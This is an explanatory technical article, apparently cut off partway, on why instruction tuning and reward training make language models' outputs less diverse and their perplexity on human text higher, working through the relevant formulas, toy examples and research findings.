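# Why instruction tuning lowers output diversity and raises perplexity, and how to measure both

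## Base models, instruction tuning and the two quantities compared

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train it further to answer questions and carry out requests, which has two well-documented side effects. The model's answers to any one prompt become more alike, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The model also predicts ordinary human writing less well than its base model did, as Li, Shi and colleagues showed in *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024). The first effect is a drop in diversity, and the second is a rise in perplexity. Each term covers several different measurements, and mixing them up causes much confusion.

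### The training stages

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A base model learns a single task: given the tokens so far, put as much probability as possible on the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Everything after the base model is post-training. The common methods are these:

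- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token task and changes the texts. The model now trains on instructions paired with good responses, which people or other models have written.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's comparisons of responses. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company describes collecting such comparisons, training a second model (the reward model) to predict which response a person would prefer, and then adjusting the language model to score highly on those predictions.
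- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but needs no reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgment with a check that a program can run, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests. Responses that pass become more likely.

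Strictly, "instruction tuning" means supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses, though many papers use it for all of post-training. A "tuned model" is a base model after instruction tuning or any later stage.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the model after each training stage. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report that the base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and then on long documents. Post-training consisted of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, the same order that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes for the previous generation. For the smaller of the two reasoning models, Karouzos and colleagues count about 2.3 million examples for SFT, 200,000 pairs for DPO and 105,000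 prompts for reinforcement learning.

The 100-billion-token stage of the Olmo 3 recipe already contains instruction data and worked reasoning, which Ettinger and colleagues included to prepare the model for post-training. A current base model may therefore have been trained on some instruction data, so the measured gap between it and the tuned model may understate the effect of all the instruction data.

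Post-training used to be a small part of training. OpenAI reported that it took under 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining for its 2022 models. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, it took about 9 of 56 days, although that includes repeated runs to choose settings.

### Chat templates

A tuned model, like a base model, only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, whose software library many researchers use to run these models, stresses this in its *Chat templates* documentation. To turn a conversation into a sequence, software applies a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends and labels the speaker's role. The usual roles are the user, the assistant and the "system", which carries general directions. The sequence stops just after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model's continuation is the answer.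 Hugging Face warns that performance drops drastically if the markers are wrong.

The template may also cause some of the narrowing. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) showed that tuned models usually give more varied answers to a bare instruction than to the same instruction inside the full template. A study that gives a base model plain text and a tuned model its template therefore changes both the weights and the input.

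### Sampling, temperature and nucleus sampling

The model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure picks the tokens. The simplest procedure draws each token at random according to its probability, appends it to the text and repeats. Most software lets the user reshape the probabilities first. Temperature, $T$, divides the raw scores $u$ that the model computes for each token in its vocabulary before they become probabilities:

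$$p_T(v)=\frac{\exp(u_v/T)}{\sum_w \exp(u_w/T)}$$

At temperature $T=1$, the token probabilities don't change. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, these become about 94% and 6% at $T=0.5$, and about 67% and 33% at $T=2$.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from the set. With four candidates at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% and $p=0.9$, it keeps the first three. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), after finding that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote incoherent text when they sampled from its full distribution and repetitive text when they searched for the most probable continuation. They attributed the incoherence to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable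 but together come up often. In *Mirostat* (2020), Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues traced the same two failures to the cutoff setting. They found that cutting off too much makes the text more predictable as it gets longer, until it loops, while cutting off too little lets it become incoherent.

These settings change diversity without any training, so a diversity figure means little without them. Yun and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 with $p=0.9$. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 with $p=0.95$ for every model, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Using the same settings for every model makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it understates how diverse the base model's output is at its recommended temperature.

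### Entropy and three kinds of perplexity

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability: a certain token carries none, and a rare one carries a lot. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution $p$ about its own samples:

$$H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is in bits if calculated with base-2 logarithms and in nats if calculated with natural logarithms. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

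Perplexity starts from the average surprise of a model $q$ about a given text of $N$ tokens, and exponentiates it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Because the average is taken over tokens, two models' perplexities are directly comparable only if the models split text into tokens the same way, as a base model and its tuned version normally do.

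The formula leaves open who wrote the text and which model scores it. There are three common answers:

- Human-text perplexity: people wrote the text, and the model under study scores it.
- Self-perplexity: the model under study both wrote the text and scores it.
- External perplexity: the model under study wrote the text, and a separate, fixed model scores it. Many papers use the name "generative perplexity" for this.

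A toy example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose people use four words equally often after a certain prompt. The base model gives each word a probability of 25%. The tuned model gives one word 97% and the others 1% each. An outside scorer gives that same word 70% and the others 10% each.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-text perplexity | 4 | 32 |
| Self-perplexity | 4 | 1.2 |
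| External perplexity | 6.1 | 1.5 |

The tuned model is eight times worse on the first measure and looks far more certain on the other two. Li and colleagues found the same split between the first two rows in real models. After RLHF, the models had higher perplexity than their base models on human text and lower perplexity on their own. The claim that instruction tuning raises perplexity therefore applies mainly to human text, and low perplexity on a chatbot's answers does not refute it.

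Low self-perplexity does not indicate quality either. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 and argued that good sampling should produce text about as surprising to the model as human text is, because text that was much less surprising tended to be repetitive. Self-perplexity also depends on the sampler, because dropping unlikely tokens leaves only text that is easy for the model to predict.

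External perplexity depends on the choice of scorer. GPT-2 Large, the scorer in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), is a common choice. Even with one scorer, the arithmetic varies. That paper averages the surprise over all texts and then exponentiates, whereas *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) uses GPT-2 Large to compute a perplexity for each text and then averages those, which gives a higher figure whenever texts of equal length differ in how predictable they are. And highly repetitive text can score well on external perplexity, as *Generative Frontiers* (2026) points out. The reason is that the measure turns the usual test around: *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes it as putting the generator where the human data used to be, so nothing penalizes a generator for the human writing it never produces. (Splitting the average surprise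 into an entropy and a divergence makes this exact.)

### Three levels of diversity

"Diverse output" can refer to the words inside one response, to several responses to one prompt, or to responses across many prompts.

Variety within a single response means little repetition. A common measure counts how often each token occurs in the text and takes the entropy of those frequencies. This differs from the entropy of the model's predictions, as *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* cautions about its own formula. For example, a model can be almost certain of every next token and still write a paragraph that repeats hardly any words.

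Within-prompt diversity is how much several responses to the same prompt differ from one another. It is the main subject of the research on instruction tuning. Measuring it requires more than one response per prompt, so Yun and colleagues drew 10 for most of their tasks, and Karouzos and colleagues drew 16. Averaging scores for single responses cannot measure it, because repeating a high-scoring text does not lower the average. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves this for a benchmark that rewards low external perplexity and requires a certain variety of words within each text, with both scores averaged over texts. A generator that only repeats two documents can achieve the best possible result on such a benchmark. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves that for any distribution over a finite collection of texts of equal length, some distribution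 over at most three of those texts has exactly the same two scores. Both papers are about diffusion models, which do not write strictly from left to right, but the proofs hold for any text generator.

Diversity across prompts is how much the responses to different prompts differ. A model could give ten different answers to each question and still open every answer with the same compliment and close with the same offer of help. Kirk and colleagues, cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that RLHF lowers diversity both within prompts and across them.

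### How the narrowing came to notice

The effect got its popular name, "mode collapse", from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which a writer using the name janus posted on 8 November 2022 for the AI safety company Conjecture and on the forum LessWrong. The term comes from image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture. janus compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, OpenAI's instruction-following model. When janus entered the question "are bugs real?" several times at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 returned nearly the same paragraph each time, with the message that there is no one answer, and it often gave individual tokens a probability above 99%. The base model's continuations varied widely. On a request for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly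 favored 97.

To test whether the tuned model was simply a base model at a lower temperature, janus raised the temperature. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the model stopped giving the stock answer. Small edits in the middle of a response also mostly failed to change the outcome, because the model tended to return to almost the same closing sentence. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that the collapse occurred most reliably for questions and instructions, while a prompt imitating a Python interpreter produced fairly even random numbers.

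The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* ended with "due to RLHF", which was wrong. janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, corrected the post and published a separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had hinted at this in a January 2022 footnote, which said that its deployed models came from a "similar but slightly different" method. It then disclosed that the method was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, from Scale, the company that supplied the human feedback, gives the same account and identifies the next model, text-davinci-003, as the one trained with RLHF.

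So the best-known early example of "RLHF mode collapse" was a case of supervised fine-tuning. RLHF may still have contributed, though. When a reader of the correction asked which models had written the top-rated outputs, Jan Leike of OpenAI answered that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. The fine-tuned model may have copied some of its narrowness from those earlier models.

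A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, ran the random-number prompts on text-davinci-003. The number 97 no longer dominated the answers, and across four prompts the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. Commenters pointed out that davinci was the wrong baseline for text-davinci-002, which descends from a different base model, code-davinci-002. The evidence on both sides is thin because it comes from a handful of prompts and from models whose training data nobody outside OpenAI could inspect.

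One commenter in that discussion objected to the measurement itself. janus's post had passed on a story from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that the company had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's text ended with a wedding party. The commenter argued that such a model might have normal next-token entropy, with plenty of options at every step, even though every story ended in the same place. The commenter suggested comparing whole responses by their meaning.

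## What theory predicts about diversity and perplexity

Write $p$ for the distribution of human text after some prompt and $q$ for a model's distribution after the same prompt. The model's average surprise on the human text is the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting $\log p(y)$ inside the sum splits it in two:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)+\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

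A model's perplexity on human text is the exponential of its cross-entropy, which is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of human text, which training the model cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human text to the model, the extra surprise from predicting people's words with the model's probabilities. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If tuning raises human-text perplexity, the divergence must have grown.

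If people use four continuations equally often, as in the earlier example, and a base model has learned this exactly, both perplexities are 4. Suppose tuning then moves the model's probabilities to 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Self-perplexity falls to about 1.8, because it depends only on the model's own entropy, while human-text perplexity rises to about 9.8. The human entropy is still 2 bits, but the divergence has risen from 0 to 1.3 bits. The surprisal of the favored continuation has dropped from 2 bits to 0.23, but that of each of the other three has risen to 4.3, and people still use those three 75% of the time.

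The same identity applies to external perplexity. If a generator $g$ writes the text and a fixed model $s$ scores it, the average surprise is $H(g)+\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s)$. Repetitive text scores well because it lowers $H(g)$. The expression doesn't include human text.

The converse does not hold: a rise in human-text perplexity does not show that a model has narrowed. Suppose that people favor one continuation, with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and compare three models:

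| Model's probabilities | Self-perplexity | Human-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 (matches people) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 (flatter) | 4 | 4 |
| 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 (shifted) | 1.8 | 17.4 |

The flatter model is more diverse than human text and the shifted model is exactly as diverse, yet both predict human text worse, the shifted model worst of all. Some papers define diversity by the loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) does so on the grounds that a model can only achieve a low loss by covering most of what people write. Under that definition, any rise in perplexity on human text is a loss of diversity. "Coverage" is a better name for what the loss measures, since the shifted model has poor coverage but normal variety.

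### Supervised fine-tuning copies the spread of its data

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the same cross-entropy, but on the fine-tuning responses instead of general text. If $d$ is the distribution of those responses, the loss is $H(d)+\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,q)$, and a model with enough capacity and data would reach $q=d$. If the people writing the responses chose the first of the four continuations 85% of the time, fine-tuning would produce the tuned model in the first example.

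Supervised fine-tuning should make a model less diverse only if the training data is less diverse than the model's outputs, and more diverse if the data is more diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were less diverse than the target data before fine-tuning and others more diverse, and that fine-tuning could bring either kind closer to the target. Karouzos and colleagues found that the largest loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning occurred with responses from only two teacher models. This also fits the prediction, although the training runs they compared differed in other ways.

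Two features of instruction data tend to reduce output diversity, even if many people wrote the data. First, such datasets often have only one response per instruction. The observed distribution of responses to that instruction then has zero entropy, and a model that memorized the data would repeat the same response every time. Any remaining variety has to come from generalizing across similar instructions. Second, the writers may share a house style, such as a direct answer followed by a tidy list, even when their responses otherwise differ.

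A house style can also raise perplexity on human text without reducing output diversity. If the training responses are as varied as web text but written in a different register, fine-tuning produces the shifted model from the table. Lower diversity and higher perplexity can therefore have separate causes, even in a single training run.

### The optimum of reward training with a KL penalty

RLHF usually maximizes a reward while penalizing departure from the starting model $\pi_0$:

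$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much a departure costs. To find the best $\pi$, write the penalty as the average of $\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_0(y)$ and move the reward inside the logarithm as $\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. The objective then becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z,\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

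where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Only the first term depends on $\pi$. It is never above zero, and it reaches zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the starting probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and normalized. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* takes its title from this form, in which the starting model has the role of a prior and the reward that of evidence. DPO aims at the same optimum.

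Normalization cancels when two responses are compared:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio from the starting model doesn't change, whatever $\beta$ is. If they differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the gap. Two responses that start at 50/50, with a reward gap of 0.2 and $\beta=0.05$, end at about 98/2, because $\exp(4)$ is about 55. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With a gap of 0.1 and $\beta=0.001$, a setting they describe as common, the better response becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

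A rare response can become more likely than a common one if its reward is high enough. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the common response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the starting model, and the rare one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two should become equally likely at $\beta=0.25/1.9$, or about 0.13. The simulated optimum did switch from the common response to the rare one between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$, so $\beta$ also determines which response the model concentrates on.

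The 98/2 example predicts both side effects. If people use the two responses equally often, perplexity on human text rises from 2 to about 7.5, and self-perplexity falls from 2 to about 1.1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that every response with a non-zero probability under the starting model also has a non-zero probability at the optimum. The proof is correct, but it rules out only a probability of exactly zero. A response with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in 16 samples.

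### Preference collapse

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between the two rewards. A natural standard for diversity is that a language model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the usual RLHF objective does not meet this standard, even with a perfect reward model.

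Without a KL penalty, maximizing reward means always answering $y_1$, even if only 51% of people prefer it. With the penalty at $\beta=1$, the tuned model's preference between two responses is the product of the starting model's preference and the reward model's preference, renormalized. If the reward model matches a 60/40 split among people and the starting model splits 90/10, the products are 0.54 and 0.04, so the tuned model splits about 93/7. It would match the human 60/40 split only if the starting model were indifferent. In the limit where the starting model gives one response all the probability, the reward has no influence, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They also show that replacing KL with any other f-divergence, a broad family of penalties, does not remove this bias.

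Xiao and colleagues checked whether starting models are that lopsided by drawing pairs of responses from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The relative probability within a pair was very often close to 0 or 1. They suspect this is due to differences in response length, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by another factor below one. That weakens the observation as evidence about diversity, because long responses may still be common as a group. Any one of them is improbable, but there are vastly more of them than short ones.

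At $\beta=1$ the distortion comes from the starting model, but at the values developers use, most of it comes from $\beta$ itself. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. They show that if a share $s$ of people prefer a response, its probability at the optimum is proportional to $\pi_0\,s^{1/\beta}$, so $s$ is raised to a power between 10 and 100. An 80/20 split at $\beta=0.1$ becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. Slocum and colleagues argue that tuning would therefore settle on one of two synonyms that people find about equally good. The strength of this effect depends heavily on $\beta$. A 52/48 preference becomes about 69/31 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 99.97/0.03 at $\beta=0.01$, while an exact tie is unchanged at any $\beta$.

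Amplifying the majority preference removes noise, as a vote does, when raters disagree because of random error. It is harmful if the disagreement reflects real differences in taste or opinion. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this is probably random error.

Both groups propose to change the penalty. It contains an entropy term, which rewards variety, and a cross-entropy term, which rewards responses that the starting model finds likely:

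$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_0)$$

Slocum and colleagues give the two terms separate coefficients. Xiao and colleagues keep only the entropy term, with a coefficient of one. The optimum is then proportional to $\exp(r)$, so it reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. On OPT-1.3B, this produced text with a self-perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Nearly all possible token sequences are gibberish, and a reward model trained without gibberish may score it too highly. Xiao and colleagues then applied the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. This lowered the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

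### A preference for typical text

Equal rewards preserve the starting ratios, so on a request with many equally good answers, such as a joke, the argument so far predicts no narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that the rewards aren't equal, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as the true quality of a response plus a bonus for being typical, and use the base model's log-probability as the measure of typicality:

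$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

Substituting this into the optimum turns the bonus into an extra power of the base probability:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the power is 3. The probabilities of three equally good answers shift from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the base model to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, because typicality breaks the tie in favor of the most common answer.

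The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the response to which a base model assigned higher probability was also rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model, with standard errors of about 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more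 often than chance.

A positive $\alpha$ looks well supported, but its interpretation is less certain. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and a base model may also assign that one a higher probability. Part of $\alpha$ could then reflect real quality. The four other datasets do not control for correctness, and the ratings in one of them, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

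The data supports the direction of the bias much better than it supports any particular amount of sharpening, because Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens, 0.57 on the per-token scale corresponds to about 0.003 on the whole-response scale. At $\beta=0.05$ that gives a power of about 1.06, while using 0.57 directly would give 12.4.

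The paper's remedy, verbalized sampling, is a prompt that asks for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes instead of one. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model returns the most typical response to any request, which is one particular joke when the user asks for a joke but a varied list when the user asks for a distribution of jokes. When asked directly for a joke about cars, a model gave the same one all five times, and with verbalized sampling it gave five different ones. In creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct prompting and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked to name US states, Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

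These results show that the tuned models could still produce the alternatives. They are weaker evidence that typicality bias is the cause, because the prompt should work equally well on a model that lost diversity for some other reason. The method takes more tokens per usable answer, and weaker models sometimes write worse when they produce the whole list.

### When sharpening lowers human-text perplexity

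If the base model matches people exactly, raising its probabilities to a power above 1 makes it worse at predicting them. In the three-answer example, cubing takes human-text perplexity from 2.8 to 3.5 and self-perplexity from 2.8 to 1.9. But if the base model had been too spread out, and people's real proportions were 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, the same cubing would have lowered human-text perplexity from 2.3 to 1.9.

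A derivative gives the general rule. Let $L(s)$ be the loss on human text after raising the model's probabilities to the power $s$ and renormalizing. At $s=1$ its slope is

$$L'(1)=L(1)-H(q)$$

If the model's entropy is higher than its loss on human text, a little sharpening improves prediction, and if the entropy is lower, sharpening makes prediction worse. The comparison goes back to *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), and Cao and colleagues call a model calibrated when the two quantities are equal.

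Base models usually have too much entropy in long texts. Cao and colleagues measured four model families, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found that entropy per token rose as a generated text got longer, while loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. They suggest that a model eventually samples a token that was rare in its training data, which leaves it in an unfamiliar context and makes the next prediction less certain. The gap between entropy and loss shrinks only slowly as models get larger. For ordinary prose, the scaling trend implies that reducing it tenfold would take roughly ten billion times more data. Some of a base model's diversity is therefore accumulated error, and tuning could in principle remove it and also improve the model's predictions of human text.

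The obstacle is computation, because the power has to apply to the probability of the whole text, and renormalizing would require a sum over every possible text. Software applies temperature to each token separately, which is a different operation. Suppose a model opens with A or B equally often, A has only one continuation, and B has ten equally likely ones. Squaring the whole-text probabilities and renormalizing raises A's share to 91%, because each text that begins with B had a probability of only 5%. A token temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probabilities, leaves the opening at 50/50.

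The difference also explains why raising the temperature is a poor way to restore diversity to a tuned model. Reward training sharpens the distribution over whole responses, while a high temperature flattens the distribution for each token, even where only one choice makes sense. Slocum and colleagues show a DPO model producing fragments of code in the middle of a story at a temperature of 1.4. Similarly, raising the temperature made text-davinci-002 produce nonsense before it stopped giving its stock answer.

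Cao and colleagues prove that an efficient procedure could reduce entropy without raising the loss on human text, if it had access to an accurate predictor of how uncertain the rest of a text will be. They regard the procedure as impractical, but the proof means that a model could in principle lose diversity without getting worse at predicting human text. Existing methods lower entropy but raise the loss, and Cao and colleagues measured this effect in instruction tuning too.

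### Mass-covering and mode-seeking training

KL divergence is not symmetric, and many explanations of collapse depend on the difference between its two directions. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which averages over text from the target and becomes large when the model gives very low probability to some of that text. Researchers call it mass-covering. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$, averages over the model's own text and becomes large when the model produces text that is very unlikely under the target. It penalizes omissions only lightly, so researchers call it mode-seeking. The derivation of $\pi^*$ shows that KL-penalized reward training minimizes reverse KL toward $\pi^*$.

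Take a target with two good answers and two bad ones, at 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, and compare two imperfect models:

| Model's probabilities | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL favors the model that covers both good answers but puts half its probability on bad ones, while reverse KL favors the model that gives almost no probability to one of the good answers.

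GX-Chen and colleagues object that a third model, identical to the target, would score zero on both divergences. The preference for one peak appears only if the model is too simple to represent the target, as when a single bell curve is fitted to two peaks. Large language models are flexible enough that the choice of divergence shouldn't matter much at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the target instead. According to the 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the target's probability concentrates on a single high-reward region under common settings, so a perfect optimizer would produce a collapsed model.

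That claim combines two cases, and "designed to mode collapse" fits the first better than the second. In the first, rewards are unequal and $\beta$ is small, so the target is narrower than the starting model. In the second, rewards are equal, as when every correct solution to a math problem scores 1. The target then has one peak only if the starting model already strongly preferred one correct solution, so training preserves an imbalance rather than creating one.

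*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of diversity to the use of reverse KL, the explanation that GX-Chen and colleagues reject. The paper shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the target becomes the starting model with wrong answers removed and correct ones in their original proportions. That target keeps all the variety among correct answers, so it does not explain the loss. As $\beta$ shrinks, the reward dominates each update, and hardly anything pulls the model back toward answers it has dropped.

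GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for either answer. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed onto a single answer. Most of these ended on 1, which the starting model preferred, but at least one ended on 2. The target keeps the starting model's proportions of 1s and 2s, so it cannot explain a run that ends on 2. The course of training must also have affected the outcome, at least in this experiment.

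For example, suppose a model has one adjustable score per answer and gives correct answer A with a probability of 60%, correct answer B with 20% and a wrong answer with 20%. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.8. Gradient ascent on expected reward changes each score by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is +0.12 for A, +0.04 for B and −0.16 for the wrong answer. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, although both are correct. A KL penalty would eventually restore their original ratio of three to one, but without it the ratio stops changing once the model no longer gives the wrong answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective, with the KL penalty only opposing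 it, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability.

Replacing the penalty with forward KL may not help. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the resulting target, $\beta\pi_0(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward. This target also keeps the starting model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, and training with the forward-KL penalty doesn't minimize forward KL toward any fixed target. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, a different proposal with a similar name, does minimize forward KL, toward the filtered distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL to trade accuracy against coverage. GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward, adding a bonus for good answers that are unlikely under the starting model, so that all good answers are equally probable in the target. Many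 of their runs with this change produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

### Assumptions that real training breaks

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes a model that has reached the exact optimum. Real training runs stop long before that, partly on purpose, because optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model makes the output worse. Early stopping leaves the model somewhere between $\pi_0$ and $\pi^*$. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the bias but cannot remove it, because training still moves the model toward a biased target. The 99.9999% figures are therefore limits that training moves toward, not forecasts for a particular model.

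$\pi_0$ is also usually the model from the previous training stage, rather than the base model. Any narrowing from supervised fine-tuning is therefore already present when reward training starts, and the penalty keeps the model close to that narrowed distribution. Some recipes omit the penalty, which leaves $\pi^*$ undefined. Karouzos and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 does this. Other recipes include a penalty but may not compute the intended one. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, may have estimated forward KL by accident. DPO trains only on a fixed set of response pairs, and its loss does little to control how probability is distributed over other responses.

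For perplexity, the theory's largest gap is that all of these results concern responses to the prompts used in training, whereas researchers usually measure human-text perplexity on encyclopedia articles, stories or web pages. A KL penalty on chat prompts does not directly limit how the model's predictions for a news article may change. Whether they change depends on how training generalizes, which the formulas do not describe. Li and colleagues explain the measured rise in perplexity differently, by a shift from predicting text to planning whole responses.

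## Perplexity measured on human text and on the models' own text

### Human text before and after RLHF

Li and colleagues scored the same documents with base models and with the RLHF models built from them. They compared Llama 2, an open base model from Meta, with two tuned versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2. They also compared OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, with its RLHF version. The documents came from nine collections in four groups:

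- Typical training text: Wikipedia, the web collection C4 and scientific papers.
- Text from after the models' development: BBC news and newer scientific papers.
- Instruction data: the Humpback dataset.
- Chat data: OASST1 and two sets of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness.

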